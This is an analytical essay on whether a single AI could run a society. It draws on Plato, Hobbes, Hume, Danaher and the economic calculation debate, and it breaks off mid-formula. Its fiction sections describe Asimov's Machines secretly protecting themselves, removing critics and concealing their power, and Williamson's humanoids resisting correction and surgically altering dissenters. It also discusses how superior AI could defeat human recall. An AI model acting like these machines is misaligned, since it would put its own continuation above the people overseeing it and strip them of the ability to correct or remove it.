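# Could a centralised AI run a society? Capability, unified agency and public acceptance

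## What it would mean for one AI to run a society

In a centralised AI government, one artificial intelligence (AI) system makes or controls a society's main decisions, such as what the laws are, who pays which taxes, how public money is spent, and when the police or the army act. No country works this way. Science fiction writers have imagined it many times, economists argued over a similar idea, central economic planning, for much of the twentieth century, and some governments now hand parts of their work to AI systems.

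People who discuss the idea tend to raise three requirements, all much older than computers. The AI would have to govern better than human administrators do (the capability condition). It would have to act as one decision-maker with consistent aims (the unity condition), though some writers deny that this matters. The people under it would have to keep complying willingly, even when its decisions went against them (the acceptance condition).

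### Four grades of involvement

"Running a society" is a vague phrase, and two people arguing about it may have different kinds of AI in mind. A national budget is a more concrete example of the work involved. Every year a government estimates what it will collect, sets taxes, divides the money among hospitals, pensions, roads and soldiers, pays it out, and checks where it went.

An AI could **advise**. It would forecast revenue, draft a budget and warn that the pension fund will run short in ten years, and ministers and the legislature would be free to use, change or reject the draft. It could **carry out decisions** that people have made. Once the legislature passed the budget, the AI would release the payments, choose which tax returns to audit and freeze the account of any department that overspent. It could **decide subject to recall**. Its budget would take effect unless a human body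 overruled it, and that body could also remove the AI from the job. Or it could **decide without recall**, so that nobody could overturn its budget or remove it.

An arrangement counts as centralised AI government only if the AI makes the decisions and its authority extends well beyond one function. An AI that set the budget while people controlled the courts, the army and the rest of the law would not count, however powerful it was.

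A better-known scale sorts automated systems by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. It comes from the debate over military drones, and *The Threat of Algocracy*, by the philosopher John Danaher, applies it to tax enforcement. With a person in the loop, algorithms pick targets for audit only when an official asks. With a person on the loop, the system sifts the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses by itself, and officials choose whether to act on them. With people out of the loop, the machines do everything. The scale is useful, but it measures how involved people are in each decision, whereas the four grades measure who holds the power. An AI could send out ten million pension payments with nobody watching while power remained with the legislature that set the pensions.

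The grades describe formal arrangements, and practice can drift away from them. Danaher points out that officials who are formally in the loop may still be poorly placed to second-guess a system whose reasoning is too complex for people to interpret. For example, a finance minister who has signed the AI's draft every year for ten years, and who could not say what was wrong with this year's, still has the power to refuse but has more or less stopped using it. The definition therefore covers an AI that *controls* decisions as well as one that makes them.

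People can also gradually lose the ability to recall an AI. Legislatures hand power to central banks and regulators on the understanding that they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a far more capable AI would undermine this arrangement, because it would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. He therefore asks that overriding the AI should never require abilities that the overriding body lacks. If it did, people would be unable to use their legal right to recall the AI.

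*Algocracy* is a much broader term than centralised AI government, since a country could be thoroughly algocratic with no AI in charge of it. Danaher took the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses it for a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind public decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. One example is a tax office whose software picks which returns to audit. Danaher explicitly sets aside the case of computers that seize power for their own ends.

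### Capability and Plato's navigator

In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that governing is a skill few people have, and that those few should rule. Socrates compares it to steering a ship. He describes a captain who is taller and stronger than anyone else aboard, but who is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that steering can't be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship, help themselves to the stores, and call whoever was cleverest at helping them take over a pilot. A real pilot has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds. Socrates adds that people who want good government should go to someone able to provide it, as a sick man goes to a doctor.

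With an AI in place of the pilot, this is the capability condition. But everyone aboard a ship presumably wants to reach the same port, while a society also has to choose its goals. Setting a budget involves predicting how much a higher fuel tax would raise, but also deciding whether to spend the money on schools or pensions, and it is far from obvious that skill settles the second question. Plato thought it did, since his philosophers know what is good as well as how to achieve it. He also required them to be truthful, just and temperate. The political theorist Robert Dahl objected that no actual group of people could meet such demands. As Rost observes, a superintelligent AI might seem to meet at least the demands on knowledge, which raises the question of whether Dahl had found a fault in human beings or in rule by experts as such.

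"Governing better" also bundles together abilities that can come apart, and it helps to separate four of them.

- **Gathering knowledge.** The AI has to find out what firms earn, which hospital roofs leak and how many people will retire next year. Some of this sits in databases. Some of it people all over the country know without ever having written it down, which is the root of Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, his argument that no one mind can collect all the knowledge an economy runs on.
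- **Computing a plan.** Among an enormous number of possible budgets, the AI has to find one that adds up and serves its aims better than the others.
- **Predicting how people respond.** Plato's pilot has the easier job here, because a storm does not change course when he forecasts it. Taxpayers do. If the AI announces a higher tax on house sales from April, people will hurry to sell in March, and the revenue forecast will be wrong because of the very plan it was meant to support.
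- **Getting the plan carried out.** Inspectors have to inspect, departments have to stop spending when the money runs out, and people have to pay.

Evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others. Danaher makes a good case that algorithms can help against tax evasion. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and their employees sometimes miss connections between separate pools of financial data, which software can search continuously. He adds that algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields. These points concern gathering knowledge and making predictions on narrow questions. They do not show that an AI could design a good tax system, or that anybody would pay the tax.

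### Unity and Hobbes's undivided sovereign

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war in England that he blamed on divided power. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* he lists a sovereign's powers, including making law, judging disputes, commanding the army, raising money and supervising what people teach, and argues that they work only together. A ruler who gives away the army can no longer enforce the courts' judgments, and he cannot keep an army if he gives away the power to raise money.

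Hobbes returns to the point later in the book, in the part titled *Of Common-Wealth*, with the example of a country where an assembly controls taxation, one man commands, and new laws need the agreement of both and of a third body. He argues that such a country will sometimes lack good laws and more often lack money. He considers it three factions, or three "Persons" in his vocabulary, rather than one government.

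A modern reader might call them three agents. An *agent* is a system whose beliefs, aims and actions fit together well enough to treat it as one decision-maker. An AI that expects a deficit, aims to hold down the debt and cuts spending accordingly is an agent in this sense. If the part of it that forecasts expected a surplus while the part that spends prepared for a deficit, the description would start to fail. A *distributed system* consists of many AI systems that divide the work of governing with no single one in charge: one sets taxes, another runs the hospitals, another the power grid, and they bargain over the money. The unity condition rules this out. (Nick Bostrom's term *singleton*, for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, takes the same thought to the scale of the planet.)

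Hobbes supports the unity condition less clearly than he seems to. His sovereign can be a "man, or assembly of men", and the members of an assembly often disagree. His argument requires one place where disagreements are finally settled. Several AI systems with a fixed procedure for settling their disputes might provide that, and whether they would then be one agent depends partly on how strictly one reads "fit together". The history of the United States also counts against his prediction that divided powers destroy each other. The country has split taxation, military command and lawmaking among separate bodies since 1789, and its civil war was not fought between Congress and the President.

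Hobbes's argument against recall is harder to answer. He argues that subjects cannot depose their sovereign, partly for a practical reason. If some of them claim that the sovereign has broken its terms and others deny it, there is no judge to decide between them, and they are back to fighting. Appointing a judge over the sovereign does not help, because that judge becomes the real sovereign and needs a judge in turn. On this reasoning, if an AI decides subject to recall, the sovereign is whoever can recall it, not the AI. The AI would still make the main day-to-day decisions, which is enough for centralised AI government, but people who could dismiss it would be in a very different position from people who could not.

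### Acceptance and Hume's guards

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume was struck by how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the many always have force on their side, rulers have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

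Hume divides this opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that government benefits people generally, and that the present one does so as well as any other they could easily get. Opinion of right is the belief that someone is entitled to power or to property. An AI that ran the budget well might earn a favourable opinion of interest within a few years. Opinion of right seems harder to earn, because Hume thought it grows with age as people become attached to their ancient government, and even to its old names. People would not yet have that attachment to a new AI.

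Acceptance can also vary by issue. In another essay, "Of the Origin of Government", Hume remarks that a sultan is master of any individual's life and fortune but cannot impose new taxes, while a French king can tax as he pleases but would be in danger if he attacked his subjects' lives and fortunes. Similarly, people might let an AI schedule their surgery but refuse to let it have any role in setting their income tax.

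Hume's argument has a factual premise that an AI might falsify. He says a tyrant has only one body, so the rest of his power has to come through other people, who act on their own opinions. An AI that ran its own surveillance, payment systems and armed drones would need fewer people, and could perhaps hold power with hardly anyone's good opinion. It would still fail the acceptance condition, which requires willing compliance.

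None of this settles whether the AI would have a right to rule, which is what *legitimacy* means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes authority that is merely effective from authority that has this right. On John Locke's view, for example, a government that people have consented to can be legitimate, but an occupying army that collects the same taxes just as effectively is not. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a ruler or a decision is rightful. It would rise if the occupied people came to see the army's taxes as rightful, but whether they had consented to its rule would remain a separate question. The sociologist Max Weber cared most about the belief because he thought it produces a more stable social order than self-interest or habit does. Surveys can measure this belief, but not whether a ruler has the right to rule.

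### How the conditions can conflict

Plato recognised that capability does not guarantee acceptance. In *The Republic*, a ship's crew call the true pilot a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing because he studies the sky, which is what qualifies him to steer. They cannot recognise a skill that none of them has. The pilot will not plead with them, because Plato thinks the crew should come to him.

Danaher describes a modern version. Amazon has stocked some large warehouses using an algorithm that puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This apparently wastes less and moves stock faster than the old method of keeping books with books. Everyone can grasp the purpose, but no worker can find anything without a route from the software, because no person could keep track of where everything is. Danaher fears that public decisions will go the same way. Officials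 adopt an algorithm because it is faster and more accurate, they build others on top of it, and after some years citizens live under decisions that they can neither follow nor take part in. He holds that legitimate procedures must allow citizens to do both, so the faster, more accurate system ends up less legitimate.

Danaher argues that citizens need more than a rough idea of what the software does, for instance that it looks for likely tax evaders. He thinks people under coercive authority must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, though not every line of code. He grants that engineers could in principle build more intelligible systems, but he expects obstacles, including trade secrets and machine-learning methods that leave even the programmers unsure why a system produced a given output.

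This argument is about legitimacy, not acceptance. People may happily accept an opaque system if it works, and Danaher himself expects the change to happen gradually, without their noticing. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a principled reason to accept it: an authority can be legitimate if its subjects do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment, and to establish that they need to know its track record, not its reasoning. Rost replies that subjects must still be able to judge the track record for themselves, and that a large enough gap in ability would make this impossible. On Rost's account, they would also be unable to call the AI to account, contest its decisions or shut it down, since all of these depend on being able to see what it is doing. The argument is conceptual, and nobody has been able to test it, because no such AI has existed. For smaller gaps, the effect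 could even be the opposite. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions may protect minorities from the biases of human officials (he doubts that this is automatic, because programmers can build in their own biases), and people whom the present officials treat badly might well prefer automated decisions.

Unity and acceptance can also conflict. People might tolerate an AI ruler only if courts could block it or a legislature could dismiss it, but Hobbes thought such divisions of power fatal. Hume disagreed, arguing that authority should perhaps never become wholly uncontrollable under any constitution.

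It is an open question whether an AI would have to meet all three conditions. Many human governments survive even though they administer badly or divide their powers, and all of them have some subjects who comply only because they must. An AI might survive in the same way, or it might have to meet a higher standard because it starts without any of the loyalty that old institutions enjoy. It is also unclear whether meeting all three conditions would be enough. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. The republican ideal of non-domination holds that nobody should live under another's unchecked power, however kindly it is used. That ideal would count against even a capable, unified and popular AI.

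## Asimov's Machines and Banks's Culture

No society has put an AI in charge, so the most detailed accounts of what it would be like are in fiction. An author can make the machines competent and kind, which doesn't show that real ones would be. But he then has to work out how people would live under them, what they would know about the arrangement, and what would happen to anyone who objected, and readers can argue with his answers. Isaac Asimov, Jack Williamson and Iain M. Banks all did this, and they gave quite different reasons why people might go on complying. Asimov's citizens don't realise how much the machines control, Williamson's undergo brain surgery if they are unhappy, and Banks's can leave.

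### The World Co-ordinator's investigation

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, takes place in 2052. The Earth has four Regions, each with an enormous computer, called a Machine, that works out what the farms, mines and factories should produce. Unemployment, shortages and war have disappeared. The Machines have no police and cannot make anyone obey, but people follow their instructions because the results are better.

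Then a few things go slightly wrong. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the Regions and finds that most of the trouble involves the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people. Many of its members run factories and industries, and they want to get rid of the Machines.

| What went wrong | Who lost by it | Link with the Society |
|---|---|---|
| World Steel made 20,000 long tons too much | Its directors, whose grip on the industry is weakening | Five directors are members |
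| The Mexican Canal fell two months behind after a cave-in | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, who resigned rather than accept a lower post | He is a member |
| Mercury production fell at Almaden in Spain | Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company, which is selling out to local Spaniards | At least one of the men involved was a member |
| A more efficient rival bankrupted an iodine plant in the East, with no warning from the Machine | Rama Vrasayana, its manager, who took a lesser job at the rival | He is a member |

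The head of the Eastern Region puts the losses at less than a tenth of one per cent of output, but Byerley points out that they used to be nearer a thousandth of one per cent. The official replies that the region's yeast industry, which feeds most of its people, has grown twentyfold since then, but the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes at all.

One possible explanation is that the Machines are faulty. The director of research at U.S. Robots, a robot manufacturer, says this is impossible, then admits that no human could check, because the Machines came out of ten steps in which mathematicians used each computer to help design a better one. Byerley has also asked a Machine, which replied that the matter "admits of no explanation". Another possibility is that somebody is feeding in false data, but the head of the Northern Region says a Machine would notice. It would reject an average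 July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, for example, because the figure would clash with everything else it knew, and no human could invent a whole set of false figures that agreed with one another. Byerley therefore settles on sabotage. He thinks the Society's members receive good instructions and ignore them, hoping that the public will lose faith in the Machines, and he plans to ban the Society and keep its members out of every responsible job.

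Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour, tells him he has it backwards. A Machine treats every act of disobedience as more data. If a steel company always makes five per cent more than instructed, the Machine will learn to ask for correspondingly less, and the company will end up making the right amount. Disobedience therefore can't explain the surplus steel, and Calvin concludes that the Machines meant it to happen.

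Calvin explains the Machines' motive through the three laws that Asimov's robots obey, which Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* sets out. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Because the Machines work for everyone, Calvin thinks they apply the first law to humanity as a whole. She reasons that economic breakdown would harm humanity most, and that destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of a breakdown. They therefore put protecting themselves, which comes last for an ordinary robot, ahead of obeying orders. They ease their opponents out of important positions, hurting them as little as possible, and keep quiet about it because people would be unhappy to find out.

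### Acceptance by concealment

Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley's sabotage theory fits the cases about as well as hers does, and her objection to it assumes that a Machine can predict how far each manager will stray from its instructions, an ability Asimov asserts without justifying. Her theory gets some support from Villafranca, who swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. His superiors took this for an excuse. If he was telling the truth, the Machine gave him bad figures, let part of the canal cave in (nobody died), and left him with the blame. Deseret News (2026) finds this pattern of victims more alarming than the economic losses, since the Machines know who belongs to the Society.

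Asimov, too, stipulates most of the Machines' capability without explaining it, but he thought hard about one problem they would face. Announcing a plan can change how people behave and so make the forecast behind it wrong. A Machine deals with this by also predicting how people will react to its instructions.

The story is less clear about unity, and doesn't address whether several systems with one aim amount to a single ruler. There are four Machines, and each uses the others' results as data for its own decisions. They obey the same law, but Asimov doesn't say whether they confer about the Society or reach the same policy separately. Calvin switches between "the Machine" and "the Machines" as if it made no difference.

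Acceptance is where the story gets uncomfortable. The four regional heads all comply willingly, and each has a different idea of what he or she is complying with. Ching, in the East, calls his own post a sinecure and is content to leave everything to the Machine. Ngoma, in the Tropics, considers it a labour-saving device that his people could manage without. Szegeczowska, in Europe, is glad of the peace and doesn't mind that her region has become an economic appendage of the North. Mackenzie, in the North, thinks of the Machine as a tool that does the sums while people think of the questions. None of them believes that the Machines are steering humanity's future. In form the Machines only give advice. If Calvin is right, they decide without recall, because they will block anyone who tries to remove them. (Calvin is also fairly sure that Byerley, the one official placed to check on them, is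 himself a robot.)

The public believes it has a government in which helpful computers answer questions, so its contentment doesn't show that it would accept rule by the Machines. People might stay content if they learned the truth, but the Machines evidently don't expect them to. Byerley sees at once that Calvin's theory, if it got out, would confirm much of what the Society has been saying. The Machines therefore have to keep hiding their power for as long as they hold it.

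Calvin defends the Machines by arguing that humanity never controlled its own future. It was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic forces that nobody understood. This is partly right, but a drought, unlike the Machines, does not select its victims by their opinions. She also concedes that the Machines may be leading everyone towards a farming society, or one with rigid castes, and that they would not tell people, who would fight the change. According to Asimov Reviews, the story reflects Asimov's paternalistic attitude to computers, his belief that well-programmed ones could be kinder about our future than we are. That may have been his view, but he also has Byerley object, "How horrible!", before Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

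### Acceptance by force

Three years earlier, in 1947, *Astounding Science Fiction* had published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a story about machines that follow very similar instructions much less tactfully. Sam Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. In the story, sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers with the motto "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They look like separate robots, but they are the limbs and senses of one great brain on a distant planet, which closely resembles the undivided sovereign Hobbes favoured.

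The humanoids take over without violence. Every household gets a free trial, and the service is superb. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, comes home to find that a humanoid has cleaned the house, given his daughter a music lesson and done his wife's hair. His wife is delighted. In exchange for the full service, the humanoids ask each family to sign over its property. Underhill refuses, but his customers desert him, the bank calls in his loans, and he loses his business in a court where every judge and lawyer already has a humanoid assistant. Humanoids also help with policing, and one tells Underhill that nobody will need police once every human being is under complete supervision. Up to this point, many people accept the humanoids because they are very good at what they do.

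Underhill learns about the later stages from Sledge, the old man who rents the rooms over his garage and who invented the humanoids. Sledge's earlier research had made possible a war that ruined his planet. Politicians and military adventurers then wanted his new machines for other wars, so he designed the central brain to resist any human attempt to interfere with its instructions, and he succeeded completely. The humanoids forbade most active sports, and also science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex, and kept anything lethal out of reach so that nobody could commit suicide. When a man broke into Sledge's office to kill him, the humanoids took the man away and operated on him. The next time Sledge saw him, he was smiling, said how much he liked the humanoids, and didn't remember the attack. The humanoids told Sledge that many people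 had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy. When he tried to relax the instructions, they decided that he had become as dangerous as anyone else and sent him away.

Sledge's mistake is easy to sympathise with, because a dictator cannot turn an AI to his own purposes if nobody can alter its instructions. But then nobody can correct an error in them either, and here the error was in a sentence that sounds harmless.

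The smiling man is also a problem for the acceptance condition as people usually state it, because he complies willingly and would sincerely say so in a survey. Willing compliance is evidence about a government only if the government hasn't produced it by tampering with the people who comply. The line isn't sharp, because schools, advertising and propaganda all shape what people will put up with, and Asimov's Machines do so by controlling what people know. But the more an AI could do to its subjects' minds, the weaker their approval would be as evidence, and so would any measure of perceived legitimacy based on it.

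### One voter

A ruler can also keep a familiar custom going after it has lost its old function. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), which imagines the American election of 2008, the candidates still campaign, but a half-mile-long computer called Multivac already has most of the information it needs to work out who will win. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), explains that Multivac cannot measure some vague social influences, so it selects one representative citizen and questions him. That year it picks Norman Muller. According to the University of Sydney's *‘Franchise’ (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025), the session lasts three hours and covers matters such as the price of eggs and how often he mows the lawn. His answers complete the calculation, and nobody else has to take part. Asimov Reviews connects the idea with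 the 1950s, when computers first forecast election results from a small number of votes.

Different answers from Muller might produce a different President. But he has no idea which way a remark about eggs will push the result, so he supplies data without being able to use it to get the candidate he wants. The country keeps its campaigns, its election day and its voter, and if Hume was right that people grow attached even to the old names of a government, that may be enough to keep them content.

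Multivac only decides who becomes President, which falls well short of centralised AI government. But the story suggests a test for any vote held under such a government, which is whether people who want a different outcome can get it by voting for it.

### Many Minds and no ruler

The Culture, in Banks's novels, is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people spread thinly across the galaxy. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains how it works and why he thinks something like it could work in reality.

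The Culture depends on Minds, which are AIs of enormous ability. Every starship has one, and the Mind is to the ship roughly what a brain is to a body. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings in space that can eventually hold perhaps fifty billion inhabitants each. An AI at the centre, often a Mind, runs or helps run the Orbital's transport, factories and maintenance. No Mind rules the others, and Banks describes the arrangement as socialism within each ship or habitat and anarchy between them.

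Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time. Everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected has one vote, human or machine, and the local AI usually puts the result into effect. Formally, then, an Orbital's AI carries out decisions made by vote. Alan Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, says without qualification that the Minds govern. In practice he may well be right, because the AI that implements a decision usually monitors it too, while the humans involved take turns as liaison officers with hardly any executive power. Passengers on a ship have even less say. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships will at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

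The Culture as a whole is therefore a distributed system, but a single ship comes close to being a society run by one AI, and some ships have millions of inhabitants.

Banks also makes an economic argument that he knew was unfashionable. He thought a planned economy could be both more productive and morally better than a market. In his view a market works like evolution, trying everything and keeping whatever succeeds, without distinguishing between unused material and suffering people. He thought intelligence could look further ahead and direct invention towards goals that people have agreed on. He argued that real planned economies had always lacked the continual participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and designing the plans. A blog post, *Iain M Banks knows best* (2002), objects that the individuals in a market are already planning intelligently, all at the same time,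 and that nobody can plan innovation collectively because nobody knows in advance what form it will take. Banks did want to leave some room for chance, but he doesn't explain how his planners would find out what they needed to know. He doesn't have to for the Culture, which he describes as having gone beyond planning to an economy with no material scarcity.

### Good government, abundance or the exit

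People in the Culture might put up with the Minds because the Minds govern well, because nobody lacks anything, or because anyone can leave. Banks gives them all three at once, so readers can't tell from their contentment on an ordinary day which one matters.

Abundance clearly explains much of the public's acceptance of AI rule in the Culture. Governments become unpopular mostly by giving some people what others wanted, and a society without scarcity hardly needs a budget. Banks says there is little motive for theft when the only real value is sentimental. Much of this abundance doesn't come from wise rule, because ordinary factories run on computers that the Culture's AIs regard as glorified calculators. Banks arranges it this way so that no conscious being is exploited.

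The Minds' government does have one attractive feature, which is that it would quickly find out about some kinds of failure. People in the Culture can change sex within about a year. If society treated women better than men, the number of women would rise until somebody did something about it. People can also release drugs into their own blood at will, and Banks reasons that if most of them spent most of their time drugged, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality. He is proposing to read people's satisfaction from what they do, without having to ask them. (Someone could compare these drug glands with the humanoids' surgery. The difference is that in the Culture people control the dose themselves.)

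The Idiran War comes closest to separating the three explanations. Before it began, the Culture's ships and habitats voted on whether to fight. The minority that voted against war was presumably as rich and as well governed as the majority, but this was not enough to make it accept the decision. It declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Many of its members stayed away after the war because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. Banks puts the remaining faction at millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

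The Culture failed the acceptance condition here, but it avoided a civil war because the losing side could leave. Abundance made leaving easier, since a self-sufficient habitat loses very little by it. Abundance seems to keep disputes rare, and the freedom to leave keeps the remaining ones from turning violent. It is hard to find a case in Banks's essay where good government alone persuades the losing side to comply.

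Individuals are less free to leave. A person who renounces the Culture loses access to its technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival elsewhere and may interfere if it sees fit. A murderer cannot escape supervision, because a drone follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

A bigger difficulty is that Banks's case for easy exit depends on people living in space. He argues that a state on a planet can surround and besiege a rebellious enclave, while self-sufficient ships are much harder to hold. That may be true, but it gives little reason to expect easy exit from a country on Earth. Its citizens could emigrate if another country accepted them, but they would have nowhere to go if one AI ran the whole planet.

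Joseph Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) opens with a comparison that suggests another explanation for the Culture's spread. A friend, describing the street dogs of Thailand, told Heath that dogs of any breed, once released, revert to the same universal dog within a couple of generations. On this comparison, the Culture is what civilisations turn into when left to themselves. If so, its spread would not prove that anyone had compared it with other governments and found it better.

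### Are its citizens pets?

Readers who dislike the Culture tend to say that its humans are the Minds' pets. Banks used the word himself, writing that humans and small robots aboard a starship, who aren't needed to run it, have a status somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". Horza, the main character of his first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), makes a broader version of the complaint. He is a spy who sides with the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines. Jacobs reads the Culture as a liberal utopia that may contain the seeds of its own critique.

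Unlike pets, the Culture's humans call referendums, and millions of them left over a question of war. They can also take risks, study what they like and choose when to die, unlike the people under Williamson's humanoids, whom Sledge calls "pampered prisoners". Banks saw that people hate feeling useless as much as they hate feeling exploited. His remedy is to leave them as much supervisory work as they want, and to let them feel useful "vicariously" through Contact's good works in other civilisations. The second part of this remedy is rather weak, because Contact is a small part of the Culture and few people are satisfied for long by the thought that somebody else is being useful.

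A harder version of the objection concerns dependence. Votes in the Culture take effect because the machines honour them. If the AI of an Orbital ignored a referendum, its people could protest or leave, though most of the ships they might leave on also have Minds. Banks mentions no court that could compel the AI to comply. AIs that turn out badly must accept redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile. Other AIs presumably enforce this, so the Minds may keep one another in order. The humans would still depend on the Minds' goodwill, and a believer in non-domination would object to that dependence even if the goodwill never ran out.

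Banks bases his answer on what the Minds would want. Their designers, themselves AIs, make them want to live, to experience things and to understand. He thinks such machines would find a uniform universe boring and might well agree to help the civilisation they came from. This is reasonable, but it mainly gives the Minds a reason to keep interesting creatures around, which they could do by keeping them in a well-run zoo. To take the creatures' votes seriously, the Minds would need some further motive, such as respect. Banks gives them one, but he doesn't show in the essay that intelligence or curiosity would produce it.

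### What fiction can and cannot show

A story can show that two things we assumed always went together can occur separately. One imaginary patient, smiling after his operation, is enough to show that someone can comply willingly while being treated terribly. Calvin's reasoning is also useful despite being fictional. She starts from an instruction to protect humanity and derives a motive for the Machines to protect themselves, remove their critics and hide what they are doing. Anyone can check the steps, and none of them depends on the details of Asimov's robots.

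Fiction can't show how likely any of this is, because the author chooses how the machines behave. Asimov and Williamson started from nearly the same instruction and reached opposite conclusions, largely because their machines interpret harm differently. Asimov's Machines hide their power to protect people's pride, while Williamson's humanoids plan to put a humanoid driver in every car to prevent accidents. Galaxy Press interprets the folded hands in Williamson's title and final image as a symbol of the futility of fighting back. Williamson himself later wrote a novel about the humanoids, which Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes as more hopeful.

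Authors also have opinions to advance. Jude Roberts, who interviewed Banks in 2010, describes the Culture books as a political platform as well as an ethical playground. William Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* treats "With Folded Hands" as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's stories, which is another reason not to read an ending as a forecast. Banks was unusually candid about his assumptions. He lists several things a reader has to accept, including one that would make a population easy for most governments to rule: a human-like species with no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry.

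These authors all assume that the machines can do the job, though Asimov allowed one exception. Mackenzie, the regional head who explains why a Machine can't be fooled, mentions the experienced buyers who grade cotton. A buyer pulls a tuft from a bale, feels it, perhaps listens to it crackle and touches it with his tongue, then assigns the cotton to one of about a dozen classes. He can't say how he does it, and no chemist knows exactly what he is testing, so there is no data to give the Machine. When Asimov published the story, economists had already been arguing for thirty years about whether a central planner could ever know enough.

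## Whether a central planner can know enough

The argument began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not work out what anything cost. He was writing about human planners, but he gave them advantages that make his case relevant to AI. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) point out in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that he assumed the planners were benevolent and had already settled which goods people should get. He thought they would still fail, because they would not know the best way to make those goods.

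### Calculation without prices

One of Mises's examples is a planner who has to build a railway. A tunnel through a hill would use more steel and more engineers, while a detour would use more land and track. In a market economy the planner would add up the prices and pick the cheaper route. Under the socialism Mises had in mind, the state owned all the steel, land and machinery, so nobody bought or sold them and they had no prices. The planner could measure the steel in tonnes and the land in hectares, but could not tell which route cost more.

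*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reviews the ways of comparing economic options that Mises considered. A farmer can compare more pasture with more hunting just by thinking about it, because the steps from work to food are short. A national economy has far too many steps for that. Planners could count everything in hours of labour, as some Marxists proposed, but then a barrel of oil would cost only the hours spent pumping it, however little oil was left. The remaining alternative was to use market prices, which the planners had abolished.

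Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist who defend planning, noticed that part of Mises's argument depends on the limits of the human mind. Mises wrote that no single man could ever master all the possibilities of production. That leaves open whether a machine could, which he had no reason to consider in 1920.

Another economist, Enrico Barone, had already shown in 1908 that planners could in principle find an efficient plan by solving a large set of equations. In 1936 Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving them. A planning board would announce prices for steel, machinery and so on. It would raise the price of steel if factories ordered more than there was, and lower it if some was left over. After enough rounds of trial and error, supply would match demand. Lange kept ordinary markets for consumer goods and labour. In a 1967 essay, he dismissed the trial and error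 as out of date, saying a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Planners in the Soviet Union, and later in Chile, tried to build computer networks to take over some of the market's functions.

### Hayek's objection

Hayek (1945) accepted in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists had fully worked out the conditions an ideal plan must satisfy. The rate at which one good can replace another must be the same wherever people use them. Suppose one factory could give up a tonne of copper by using two more tonnes of aluminium, while another would need five. Moving a tonne of copper from the first factory to the second saves three tonnes of aluminium, and the planner should keep moving copper until the rates match.

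But somebody has to find out the rates, and Hayek argued that nobody has them for a whole economy because the relevant facts are scattered among the people who use them. His examples, as Dapprich and Greenwood recount, include a shipper deciding on the spot how to move goods and a trader who earns a living from small differences between local prices. Such facts may be out of date by the evening. Some of the knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words or data. Asimov's cotton buyer, for example, grades a bale by feel.

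Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without hearing about the flood.

For decades economists held that Lange had won this debate. In the 1980s Don Lavoie and others argued that the two sides had been discussing different things. Lange had described a static economy, whereas Mises and Hayek were thinking of one in which tastes and methods keep changing. Lavoie even criticised Hayek for mentioning the difficulty of solving thousands of equations, because it suggested that better computers might matter.

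A planner has to collect the facts, get truthful reports from people who may gain by lying, and compute a plan. Lange's computer would have helped only with computing the plan.

### How long the sums take

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how hard the computing is. He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. The planner gives every product a weight for how valuable it is, then lists the available resources and what each way of making each product uses up. The computer looks for the set of outputs with the highest total value. For the best algorithms, the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

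$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

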